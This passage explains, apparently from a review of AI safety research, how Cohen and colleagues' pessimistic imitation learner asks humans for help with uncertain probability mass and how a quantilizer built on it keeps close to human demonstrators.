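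These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Any upper bound on the policy's KL divergence from this imitator is also an upper bound on its KL divergence from the demonstrators. The same is true of the density ratio, so a quantilizer could collect probability from the top of the imitator's ranking until it had q, and ask for help in proportion to any shortfall. It would then have the 1/q guarantee relative to the demonstrators. If people never take an action under any plausible hypothesis, the quantilizer would never take it either.

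Requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But in an unfamiliar situation, the hypotheses may disagree so much that the agent can only ask for help. The imitator cannot be computed exactly, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation. Training several models and using the lowest probability any of them assigns would be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all overlook the same hypothesis.
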